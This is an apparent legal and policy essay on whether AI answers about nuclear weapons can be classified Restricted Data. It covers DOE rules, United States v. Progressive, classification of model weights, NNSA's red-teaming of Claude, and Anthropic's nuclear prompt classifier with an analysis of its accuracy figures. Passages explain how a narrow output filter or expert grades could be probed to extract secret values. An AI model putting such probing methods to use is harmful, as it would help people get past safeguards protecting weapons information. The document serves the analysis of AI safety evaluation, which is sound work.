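If a tester found a worrying answer that no guide covered, the developer could release another model within the 90 days allowed for a decision, before learning whether it was permitted to know what the answer said. Part 1045 sets no consequence for a late decision, and the document stays protected until the decision is made.

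### Association and compilation

A document can be classified even if every statement in it is unclassified. Suppose a document contains two unclassified statements, "item 7 is part of system S" and "item 7 contains material M". Together they reveal that system S contains material M. If a classification guide lists that fact as classified, the document is classified by association. The same can happen when one or both facts are classified and together they reveal something more sensitive than either.

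A derivative classifier can make this decision because the guide already covers C. If the document's passages are marked individually, the classifier marks both A and B at C's level. Noticing the connection is the hard part. In a 2005 newsletter, the Department of Energy's classification office warned that the two facts may be far apart in a long document, or that only someone who knows the subject well may see that they are related. A reader without the guide may also work out C from A and B without knowing that C is classified.

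Compilation involves many items, often similar ones, and does not depend on a particular pair revealing a particular fact. For instance, a researcher could find any one of 500 unclassified statements about system S separately, but a file of all 500 may be valuable enough to classify because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. The newsletter's example is a series of Freedom of Information Act requests and the answers to them. Guides rarely cover such collections, and if none does, only the Director can classify a compilation as Restricted Data. Classifiers never mark individual passages in such a document, because only the collection as a whole is classified.

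A set of test questions might also be classified as a compilation, even if each question is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test cases for its classifier. The choice of topics across the set might show what concerns NNSA's experts, and checking the cases one at a time would not have ruled this out. There is no public sign that DOE considered the set classified, and Anthropic wrote that the method protected both sides' interests.

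### Why a company employee cannot settle the question

An AI company's employee might know a great deal of nuclear physics and still be unable to determine whether a piece of information is Restricted Data. If the information is new, only the Director can decide, not another agency or a contractor. If DOE has already decided, the employee needs the relevant guide, but agencies must limit even unclassified DOE guides to people with a need-to-know.

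A company that works with NNSA could have its own derivative classifier, because an agency can appoint a contractor's employee and Part 1045 defines "contractor" to include a firm performing under an "other agreement" with the government. That person could only apply existing guidance in their field of expertise. If they found no guidance, they would have to refer the question upward, as a laboratory's classifier would.

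The employee also cannot safely declare that X is unclassified. If a guide has no entry matching X, that is a reason to ask the Director, and anything that may contain Restricted Data needs a DOE review before publication. The company's experts can still contribute evidence, such as showing that X is already in textbooks, which is relevant to the first of the seven criteria.

### DOE guidance on AI-generated material

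No public Department of Energy (DOE) guidance appears to explain how to classify an AI model's output. DOE's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest. It requires personnel who are unsure whether information is classified to consult a derivative classifier or another classification expert before entering it into a model. Personnel must also consider whether their prompts, taken together, break the limits on what the tool may receive, a concern similar to compilation.

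The policy warns that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and requires staff to follow DOE's existing data spill procedures if that happens. Those procedures explain how to contain information after somebody has recognized it as controlled. The policy does not explain how to recognize it, and does not address the possibility that a model might produce a correct weapons fact that no guide covers.

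The policy would probably not apply to NNSA's classified tests. It excludes AI used in basic or applied research and AI that is part of a national security system, and it leaves DOE's contractors, who run the weapons laboratories, under existing rules.

In 2018, DOE added a provision to Part 1045 on output from classified computer systems, with printed documents in mind. Output marked as Restricted Data must be reviewed unless it is a properly marked working paper or a final product that an authorized person has already reviewed. The section cited for the review procedure contains only definitions, so the citation is probably a mistake. Read literally, the provision would cover a model's answers on a classified system if they carried Restricted Data markings, and the testers could then keep them as working papers until a classifier examined them.

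## Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

A model can state the same correct fact about weapon design on a laboratory's classified computer, in a company's own test and in an ordinary user's chat. The fact is equally dangerous in all three settings, but the procedure for classifying it depends on whether it is government information or privately generated information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information is government information if the US government owns, controls or produces it, or if others produce it for the government.

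| Where the model gives the answer | Whose information it is | Who can classify it if it is new | Public notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's classified system | Government | Director of the Office of Classification | No |
| Company test under an agreement with the government | Depends on the agreement | The Director if it is government information; otherwise the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy | Only if it is private |
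| Ordinary user's chat | Private | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy | Yes |

In the laboratory, a government tester asks the question on a government-controlled computer. A private company trained the model, but the tester is producing the answer for the government.

A company's own test is harder to categorize as government or private work. Part 1045's example of private work is work "not under a Government contract", but it also treats a firm performing under some "other agreement" with the government as a contractor. Signing an agreement with NNSA would not turn everything a company does into government information. The distinction probably depends on who asked for the work and who receives the results. If NNSA supplied the questions and the company had promised it the answers, the company produced them at least partly for the government. If the company wrote its own questions to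 decide whether to release a model, the answers look private, even if it later gave NNSA a summary. The terms of NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic are not public. OpenAI's nuclear evaluation of o1, which used experts it recruited itself and no classified information, looks like private work.

In an ordinary chat, neither the user nor the company is working for the government, so the information is private. A DOE employee who used the same service for an official task would be producing government information. The executive order on National Security Information does not cover private chats, since it applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) names the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as the only laws that impose national security controls on private information.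 It gives the example of a citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim a right to seize under the Atomic Energy Act.

### The conflict in the rules

The Atomic Energy Act's definition covers "all data", and DOE presumes that new information within the definition is classified. Taken alone, these would make X secret in the user's chat window as soon as the model produced it. But section 1045.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations says that DOE "may classify" privately generated information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may do so, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. It is unclear what the Secretary would be deciding if X were already secret.

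The government could argue that the Secretary only confirms a status X has had from the start, as the Director does for a laboratory's discoveries. A regulation cannot override a statute. DOE also wrote Part 1045 to apply to any person who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Section 1045.125 requires anyone who plans to publish material that may contain Restricted Data to obtain a DOE review first, with no exception for private authors.

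A company could reply that the presumption lasts until the Director decides, and that the Director has no power to decide about private information. The word "may" also suggests that X stays unclassified unless the Secretary acts. The rule's history supports the company too. According to Secrecy News, DOE adopted the rule after public interest groups criticized the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. A safeguard that still left every private discovery secret would have done little to answer their objection.

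Each side may be right about a different situation. If DOE has already classified a piece of information, a model that arrives at it independently has not produced anything new, and the Secretary may have nothing to decide. A later correction in Secrecy News similarly separated disputes over information the government had already classified from "qualitatively new inventions or developments". On this view, a chat answer that matches an entry in a classification guide is Restricted Data at once, while an idea that is new even to DOE needs the Secretary's signature. Part 1045 does not state this distinction, but the distinction would give effect to both provisions.

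It would also have an odd consequence, because when DOE classifies a fact, the classification covers every copy of it. If NNSA's testers obtained X from a model and the Director classified it, X would arguably be an existing secret wherever the same model repeated it, including in private chats. DOE would then have classified, without the Secretary's decision or a public notice, part of what those users read. Neither the users nor the company could know this, since they cannot read the guide.

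The protections for private parties exist only in the regulation. If DOE adopted its proposal to give Part 1045 an expiry date and then let the regulation lapse, private parties would lose the protection of the signature and notice requirements, but the Act would still cover their information.

### The one known notice

DOE appears to have published only one notice under the rule. In June 2001 the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The notice names the process and both companies but does not identify the classified elements. A DOE official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners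 would not contest the decision, so no court had to consider whether the government could classify a private company's invention against the company's will.

The government had also treated other private work as classified. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of DOE's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News about at least one other case, which involved a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that some laser fusion technology KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s was also considered classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it after demonstrating a process, so that it could advise them on classification. Weston-Dawkes described a long history of officials approaching people in the private sector whose work needed review.

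In the cases with known details, officials dealt with a company that had a technology to protect and good reason to cooperate. A chat service produces enormous numbers of answers, and nobody at the company that runs it reads most of them, so an official would first have to learn that a particular answer existed.

No known notice concerns AI output. DOE would have to publish a notice to classify an answer from a private chat, but the notice need not reveal any details, so outsiders could struggle to recognize it. The lack of a known notice is therefore fairly good evidence that no Secretary has classified such an answer. It is not evidence about NNSA's own tests, because DOE does not announce decisions about government information. DOE might also regard a private answer as Restricted Data without a notice if the answer repeated an existing secret.

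### Answers without a human author

The rules on privately generated information assume that a person generated it. Section 1045.45 of the Code of Federal Regulations refers to information "privately generated by persons in the United States", and DOE defines "person" to include individuals, companies, institutions, governments and any "other entity". A language model could count as an entity only in a very loose sense, because everything else on the list can have legal rights or duties.

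Treating the model as a tool is simpler. Someone who works out a number with a calculator has generated the number, and by the same reasoning either the user or the company that runs the model has generated the answer. Both are persons under the definition. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes a similar approach to free speech, concluding that the First Amendment likely protects a language model's text when the model is treated as a tool, though not necessarily when it is treated as an entity.

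It could matter whether the user or the company counts as the author. If the author is a user abroad, the answer might not come from a person "in the United States", even if an American company runs the service. Section 1045.90 refers to "private entities" and does not require them to be in the United States. SILEX does not resolve the question, because the process came from an Australian company but an American one held rights to it.

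The statute does not require an author, so it could still cover a model's answer if nobody counted as the author. But the company would then find it harder to insist on the Secretary's signature and a public notice. The company therefore has a reason to claim its model's output as its own, although doing so would make it harder to deny responsibility for disclosing a secret.

DOE wrote the rule for human inventors. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide "personally and in writing". The 2018 revision dropped "personally" but kept the ban on delegation. Requiring a written decision from one of DOE's two most senior officials is workable for an occasional invention, but not for a continuous stream of chat answers.

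### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 a magazine editor sent DOE an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked whether it was accurate. Within two weeks the government obtained a court order blocking its publication (District Judge Warren, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article for *The Progressive*. On February 27 the magazine delivered a copy to DOE with a letter from its managing editor, Samuel Day. DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary concluded that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data. DOE's general counsel asked the magazine by phone on March 1 not to publish. On March 2 the assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine replied on March 7 that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March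 8, and Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9.

The magazine argued that the article contained only data already in the public domain, which any diligent person could find. The government agreed that some of it was public but maintained that a core had never been published. It also argued that it could censor even public information if someone "synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the United States. In the government's view, explaining certain concepts together for the first time created the danger.

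Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, so he did not have to rely on the broader theory alone. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the public literature did not contain the design and operational concepts Morland described. Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognize relevant information, ask the right questions or make the correct guesses. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine as proof that a capable person could learn more than the public record plainly showed.

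He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop the weapon sooner.

The First Amendment creates a heavy presumption against prior restraint, an order that stops a publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court recognized a narrow exception for matters such as troop movements in wartime, and Warren placed the technical parts of the article within it. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of decisions about Vietnam that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish. That study was historical, and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment. Warren thought the most important difference was that a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, applied to Morland's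 article. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

On March 26 Warren offered to appoint five mediators if both sides agreed. They did not, and he issued a preliminary injunction that barred publication of the Restricted Data while the case continued. An appeals judge partly refused to speed up the appeal, and the hearing was set for September 10, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Leagle (1979). Before the appeals court ruled, others published the information and the government gave up the case. The entry for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

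Parker (2009) writes in an encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for judicial decisions on classification. The precedent is weak because other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, and no appeals court endorsed this one. Also, to obtain a preliminary injunction, the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of success on the merits, not prove its whole case.

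The ruling also came before DOE required the Secretary's signature to classify privately generated information. The two officials who decided that Morland's article contained Restricted Data ranked below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. Their rank might not matter even under today's rule, because Morland had described a type of design that the government already used and kept secret. The same reasoning would largely apply to a model that worked out the design from public material.

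### The argument that AI output is born secret

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson apply the case to AI. They argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data", even if it assembled them from public sources. Morland had combined scattered facts into an explanation that was not widely known, and a model might do the same. They see a high chance that the law would treat such an answer as an unlawful communication. The government could then subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs, or ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

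Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. They suggest that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, its weights, or perhaps only the weights responsible for the information, might be born secret from the moment training encoded it. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what users see, so only the outputs might be secret. Zhang and Henderson consider open weights the more urgent problem because a developer cannot take them back.

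Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to give smaller developers a clear way to have their models evaluated. They warn that the Atomic Energy Act may override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of SB-1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024. They doubt that information controls are the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

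Their post does not discuss section 1045.90. If a model produces a weapons idea that is new even to DOE, that section gives the decision to the Secretary. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the answer was secret from birth. Their argument is stronger for answers that reproduce something DOE has already classified.

### Free speech

The First Amendment is a further obstacle, though not a complete one. Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a precedent for classifying AI research, but they conclude that such classification would be a classic prior restraint. They are writing about new rules for dangerous AI research, not about whether today's Act already covers a model's answers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly argues, in discussing licensing and research classification, that the First Amendment may give algorithms and outputs some protection but that this would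 not rule out regulation. Zhang and Henderson's post appears to be the only detailed treatment of AI output as Restricted Data in recent legal writing.

The scope of an order would matter in court. The government wanted *The Progressive* to delete certain technical passages, and Warren stressed that the magazine could still make its political case without them. A company could comply with a similar order by filtering answers about X. An order against releasing an entire model would also block everything harmless the model can write. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. But they call a restriction on releasing open models an administrative prior restraint, so a developer would still have a constitutional argument.

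### What the developer knew

An answer could be Restricted Data even if nobody committed a crime by disclosing it. The criminal provision on disclosure requires an intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, or at least a "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way.

Zhang and Henderson argue that developers might easily meet the "reason to believe" standard. In their reading, Warren largely assumed the magazine had the required state of mind once he had found the article dangerous. They add that AI companies have publicly predicted nuclear risks from their own models, and they quote Anthropic's October 2024 warning that such risks were getting closer.

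But the magazine had much more specific knowledge than a typical AI developer. DOE officials had read the article, told the editors that it contained Secret Restricted Data and warned them that publication would help other countries. A developer that predicts that a future model might be dangerous does not know that its current model will reveal a specific piece of Restricted Data to a particular user. If NNSA told a company about a specific answer and the company let its model keep giving it, the company's position would be much closer to that of *The Progressive*. Treating general warnings as proof of knowledge would also discourage companies from publishing them.

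### Wrong and unverified answers

Language models often give wrong answers confidently. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" about weapon design and does not expressly require the data to be true. Part 1045 defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge". An invented figure is not a fact, but it could arguably be data.

The risk requirement is a better reason to exclude most wrong answers from Restricted Data, because a useless design would seldom cause undue risk. Accuracy also mattered to Warren, who found that the public literature contained no correct description of the type of design used in US thermonuclear weapons. But an answer with several mistakes can still contain a correct secret.

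The problem gets worse when a model's answers vary. If a user asks for property P ten times and receives ten different values, one of them may be correct. A literal reading of the statute might make the list Restricted Data, because it contains the secret value. But the reader would not know which value is correct, so the list is much less useful than a single reliable figure. A cleared scientist who marked the correct value would give the reader that information.

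Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that a model has any secrets to reveal. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's nuclear classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is persuasive for facts that only a classified experiment could establish, but less so for facts that someone can derive or assemble from public material, as Taylor and Morland did. A model trained without secret data is less likely to give a correct answer that is secret, but it still could.

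### The status of model weights

Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations may support treating weights as classified more strongly than Zhang and Henderson suggest. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information". A file of weights is in electronic form, and if a simple question reliably makes the model state an existing secret, one can argue that the file reveals it.

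The argument is weaker if the model has to work out the secret. A skilled reader can derive results that a physics textbook does not contain, and a model that solves a problem step by step may be using general knowledge in the same way. It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorized an answer or derived it, and some systems also search the web or run calculations. Zhang and Henderson ask when a system's synthesis of information becomes classified.

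Their distinction between open and closed models also matters more for disclosure than for classification. Publishing the weights gives everyone access to them, while a closed model's filter may keep users from seeing a particular answer without changing what the weights contain. If an open model's weights are classified because they reveal X, identical weights in a closed model should be classified too, and the company would have to protect them even if no user ever saw X.

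Classifying only the responsible weights, as Zhang and Henderson suggest, would be nearly impossible if the knowledge is spread across many numbers that the model also uses for other subjects. Classifying the whole file would bring a commercial product under secrecy rules, including every backup and every server that runs it. Nothing public indicates that DOE has done this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on public sale while NNSA was preparing to test it in a Top Secret environment, so the government did not treat the weights as secret merely because a test might reveal something sensitive. But the tests may have found no secret in the weights, so this does not show what DOE would do if it found one.

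### Why publication does not declassify

If a user posts an answer containing Restricted Data on a public forum, the information remains classified under section 1045.60 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Otherwise, anyone could declassify information by leaking it. The same applies when a model repeats a secret already leaked online.

A second disclosure can also do different harm from the first. In the *Progressive* case, the government told Judge Warren that a court should examine the nature and context of earlier disclosures and compare their practical effect with that of the new one. A fact in an obscure document may be of little use until someone explains why it matters, and a model can explain this to many people at once.

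An anonymous screenshot of a chatbot's answer is unlikely to be credible enough for DOE to consider declassification, because readers know that models make mistakes. A weapons scientist's comment confirming the answer would make it far more credible. When DOE revised the Code of Federal Regulations in 2018, it replaced "public domain" with "open literature" in the rule on such comments, partly for accuracy. The new phrase describes where people can find the information without suggesting that they are free to use it.

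### Why people with access must not comment

The no-comment rule in section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming suspected secrets that appear in the open literature. If a friend shows a weapons scientist a chat with an AI model that was posted online and asks whether the model's answer is right, the scientist cannot confirm or correct it. A correction would give the friend a better answer than the model did. Rejecting only wrong answers would also be risky, because the friend could infer that an answer is right when the scientist stays silent.

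The *Progressive* case shows how much an official response can reveal. Day had asked DOE to check the article's accuracy. DOE replied that the article contained Secret Restricted Data, and the government then filed Bethe's sworn statement that it described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. Warren quoted the statement in a public opinion. In trying to keep the article from being read, the government had confirmed that Morland was right. Section 1045.65 does not let an individual scientist decide to confirm information in this way.

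Part 1045 does not define "open literature". A transcript on a public website probably qualifies, but a private chat or an unpublished test result probably does not. Scientists still may not confirm a secret that appears in an unpublished answer, because that would disclose it. If a scientist copies a posted answer that may contain Restricted Data into a report, a classifier must review the report, even though the answer is already public.

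The no-comment rule applies only to people with access to Restricted Data. An AI company's uncleared employees can discuss a posted answer without breaking the rule, although disclosure law may still limit what they say. A colleague who received access for work with NNSA can no longer tell them whether the answer is right, even though their own company's model produced it.

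## Which parts of an evaluation are likely to be classified

A cleared colleague who says nothing about a posted answer is withholding a judgment about whether it is correct. NNSA's testers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their job is to judge a model's answers. But an evaluation also produces material that is much less sensitive than these judgments, and some of it is already public. The table separates what Anthropic has disclosed from what is only likely under the classification rules.

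| Part of the evaluation | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the partnership | Unclassified | Documented |
| Threat model | Developer's general version unclassified; NNSA's detailed version probably classified | Documented for the first, inference for the second |
| Test questions | Mixed | NNSA shared some examples (documented); the rest is inference |
| Raw transcripts | Protected as classified until someone reviews them | Inference |
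| Expert grades | Often classified if a reader can match them to answers | Inference |
| Aggregate scores | Often unclassified if the questions stay secret | Inference |
| Safety conclusion | Unclassified if it is general | Inference |
| Safeguards built from the tests | Risk indicators shareable with Anthropic; classifier probably unclassified | Documented for the first, inference for the second |

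### The partnership and the threat model

Anthropic announced the partnership, so its existence is not secret. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dated the formal agreement to February 2024, two months before the red-teaming began. Even if the partnership had been unannounced, the fact that an agency works with a company would not be Restricted Data, because it is not data about weapon design. An official could, however, classify that fact as National Security Information.

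A threat model describes who might misuse a system and how it could help them. In the same card, Anthropic set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Neither threshold contains a fact about how a nuclear weapon works.

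NNSA's testers have to know which steps would stop an amateur group and where a correct hint would save the most time. DOE presumes that details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, so a ranked list of obstacles would probably be classified even if it contained no instructions. If the testers modeled their imaginary user on a real group, they may have drawn on intelligence, which is usually National Security Information. That intelligence could also be Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, because the Code of Federal Regulations extends that category to the nuclear programs of subnational groups.

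### Questions and transcripts

A question can itself reveal classified information. "How does component Q work?" shows only that someone is interested in Q, but "Why does component Q need material M?" states that Q needs M, so the question is classified if that fact is. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer among several wrong ones, so the answer key is more sensitive than the question because it identifies the correct one.

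NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts, so at least some prompts could leave the classified setting. NNSA may have written those examples specifically for the company. The questions NNSA kept probably range from harmless to secret, and the whole set could be classified as a compilation.

A raw transcript contains the tester's questions and the model's replies, so nobody can know in advance whether it will be classified. Testers would have to handle it as a working paper until a derivative classifier reviewed it. Many transcripts may turn out to be unclassified, since a model trained on public text mostly repeats public text. The others are hard to release in part, because the Code of Federal Regulations permits classifiers to mark a document containing Restricted Data passage by passage but does not require it. A forty-page transcript could therefore stay closed because of one sentence, with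 no marking to show which one.

A transcript can be harmful even if it draws only on public sources. Zhang and Henderson cite the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work. A capable model given the same task could produce a similar document, which a tester would have to treat with the same caution.

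### Why a grade can be more sensitive than the answer

If a model writes that property P of component Q is 400 units, an outsider has no reason to trust the figure, and would learn nothing from the word "correct" alone. But if an NNSA expert writes "correct" next to the answer, anyone who reads the page learns a fact about Q on the authority of the US weapons program. This fits the rule on classification by association.

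Grades on wrong answers can reveal just as much. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who sees "incorrect" knows the right answer. If P is a whole number between 1 and 1,000 and the expert marks each guess "too high" or "too low", each grade can halve the remaining range, so about ten grades are enough to find P, even if the model never knew it.

A grade loses most of this power when readers cannot tell which answer it belongs to. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, chemical and biological experts rated attack scenarios they had developed with the model, scoring the help it gave from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the scenario from 0 to 3. Anthropic showed each rating as a dot on a chart, so readers can see how worried the experts were but not which plan would work.

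NNSA could publish a chart like that, but it could not safely attach the same ratings to transcripts. The highest feasibility score means a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. Attaching that score to a nuclear design would amount to commenting on the design's viability, which DOE guidance warns can reveal Restricted Data.

The grades would also be the most useful part to a developer, because they show which answers to fix. Anthropic apparently does not get them. In the 2025 card, Anthropic wrote that NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. Without the grades, the company cannot aim its safeguards at the particular answers that alarmed NNSA and has to restrict whole topics, which is more likely to block harmless questions.

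### Scores and safety conclusions

A statement such as "The model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly" describes the model and reveals nothing about weapons to someone who has not seen the questions, so it seems unlikely to meet the definition of Restricted Data.

The same score becomes more informative if the questions leak. An outsider could ask the public version of the model those questions, and a score of 100 out of 100 would then confirm that every answer was right. Lower scores can also confirm an answer. If two versions of a model give identical answers to all but one question, and the score rises from 60 to 61, the newer version's answer to that question is right. Publishing scores by topic is also risky, because the list of topics shows what NNSA's experts consider important. NNSA can avoid most of these problems by keeping the questions secret and reporting a single rounded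 score.

A high score might also be worth hiding because it would help a malicious user choose a model. NNSA might treat such a result as National Security Information even if it contained no weapons data. The "high-level metrics" that Anthropic received could be unclassified, or NNSA could have given them only to cleared employees.

Anthropic does not publish NNSA's results, but that does not mean they are classified. A company can withhold any information it owns, and in the 2025 card Anthropic also withheld some of its own thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they were "sensitive".

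The safety conclusion is the easiest part to publish. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its models were far from the higher of its two thresholds. That threshold's wording covers nuclear weapons, although nearly all the evidence in the card is biological. A general conclusion like this reveals no weapons data, but a more detailed one could. For example, from "the model fails only at step S", a reader could learn that S is a real obstacle and that the model handled the other steps correctly.

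Under DOE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, Restricted Data should go in a separate classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. NNSA could publish the model's name, the number of testers and questions, an overall score and a conclusion, and keep the transcripts and grades in the addendum. No public document of this kind has come out of the tests of Claude.

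### How NNSA and Anthropic built a safeguard

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the clearest documented case of knowledge leaving the classified setting. The company built it from shareable risk indicators that NNSA compiled after a year of red-teaming. According to Anthropic, NNSA designed the indicators to separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

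Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff designed the classifier to work in real time, like a spam filter. They had to test it without seeing NNSA's classified material or showing the agency users' conversations, so they generated artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

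Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

NNSA's check was also a form of grading, but a much safer one, because the agency only had to confirm that a prompt belonged under "harmful" or "benign", not that any technical statement was true.

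The indicators were probably unclassified by the time Anthropic used them. The company ran the classifier on commercial traffic and offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and both would have been difficult if the list were classified. The indicators could still have been Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, but Anthropic would then have had to be careful about sharing them with competitors.

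Filtering by topic also avoids a leak that a more precise filter would create. If a filter blocked only the correct value of P, a user could learn the secret by trying values until one was blocked. A filter that blocks every detailed question about Q doesn't reveal the value this way. It does reveal that Q is a sensitive subject, so a list of indicators can still be worth protecting.

### What the published figures mean

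Anthropic reported that, in the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios first described the remaining 5.2 percent as benign conversations wrongly flagged, then corrected its story to describe them as harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

Anthropic did not give the proportion of harmful prompts in the test, but the three figures determine it. Call that proportion *h*. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate is the miss rate multiplied by *h*:

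0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, though the true proportion could be from 71 to 75 percent because Anthropic rounded its figures. FedScoop put the total at more than 300 prompts. The smallest such total that fits Anthropic's figures would include about 230 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and between 79 and 90 benign ones.

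The classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 85 benign prompts, which is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of such prompts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on all 85. So the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 percent, even for conversations exactly like the artificial ones.

That uncertainty matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful (an invented share, since Anthropic has not published one). A classifier with the reported detection rate would catch about 95 of those 100, and the usefulness of its warnings would depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

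| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 95 | about 3,500 | 3% |

Accuracy is even less informative outside the test. On this hypothetical traffic, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time without catching anyone. The same program would have scored about 27 percent in Anthropic's test.

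Anthropic reported that the classifier raised false alarms in real conversations. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed groups of flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. Reviewing flagged conversations together is sensible when individual flags are often wrong. But Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms, so readers cannot tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

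Anthropic also reported that some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and that the classifier caught these prompts. The red-teamers did not know the classifier was running, which makes the result more convincing than a planned demonstration. However, professional testers may write prompts that resemble the artificial test prompts more than a cautious wrongdoer's would. Harmful conversations that the classifier misses also go uncounted, because they are never flagged.

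Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing and did not specify whether its final figures, including the 94.8 percent, came from fresh prompts. If it reused earlier prompts, the figures are probably too favorable. At the time of the announcement, the classifier also monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were 10 percent, the classifier would catch at most about 10 percent of all harmful conversations, even if it flagged every one it monitored.

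### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Claude has any nuclear secrets to reveal. According to the AI Now Institute, she considers the exercise "both a magic trick and security theater".

The published figures show that the classifier can recognize worrying prompts, but not whether Claude knew anything dangerous. The classifier could recognize those prompts equally well if Claude replied to every one of them with nonsense. Only NNSA's unpublished red-teaming results could show what the model knew. The testers may have found very little. In that case, Anthropic would have built a precaution for later models, which is defensible but less impressive than protection against a danger that exists now.

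*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper Khlaaf co-wrote, describes the risk that general-purpose models will help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as hypothetical. It argues that attention to this risk has distracted governments from the military use of these models for surveillance and targeting. It also argues that the neural networks behind such models cannot solve tasks outside their training data.

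That last premise is less convincing now. The 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes improved "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning", which could extend to weapons questions. But the card also partly supports Khlaaf, because Anthropic's biological and chemical red-teamers found that the model seldom produced novel ideas and that some of the quantities it gave were guesses.

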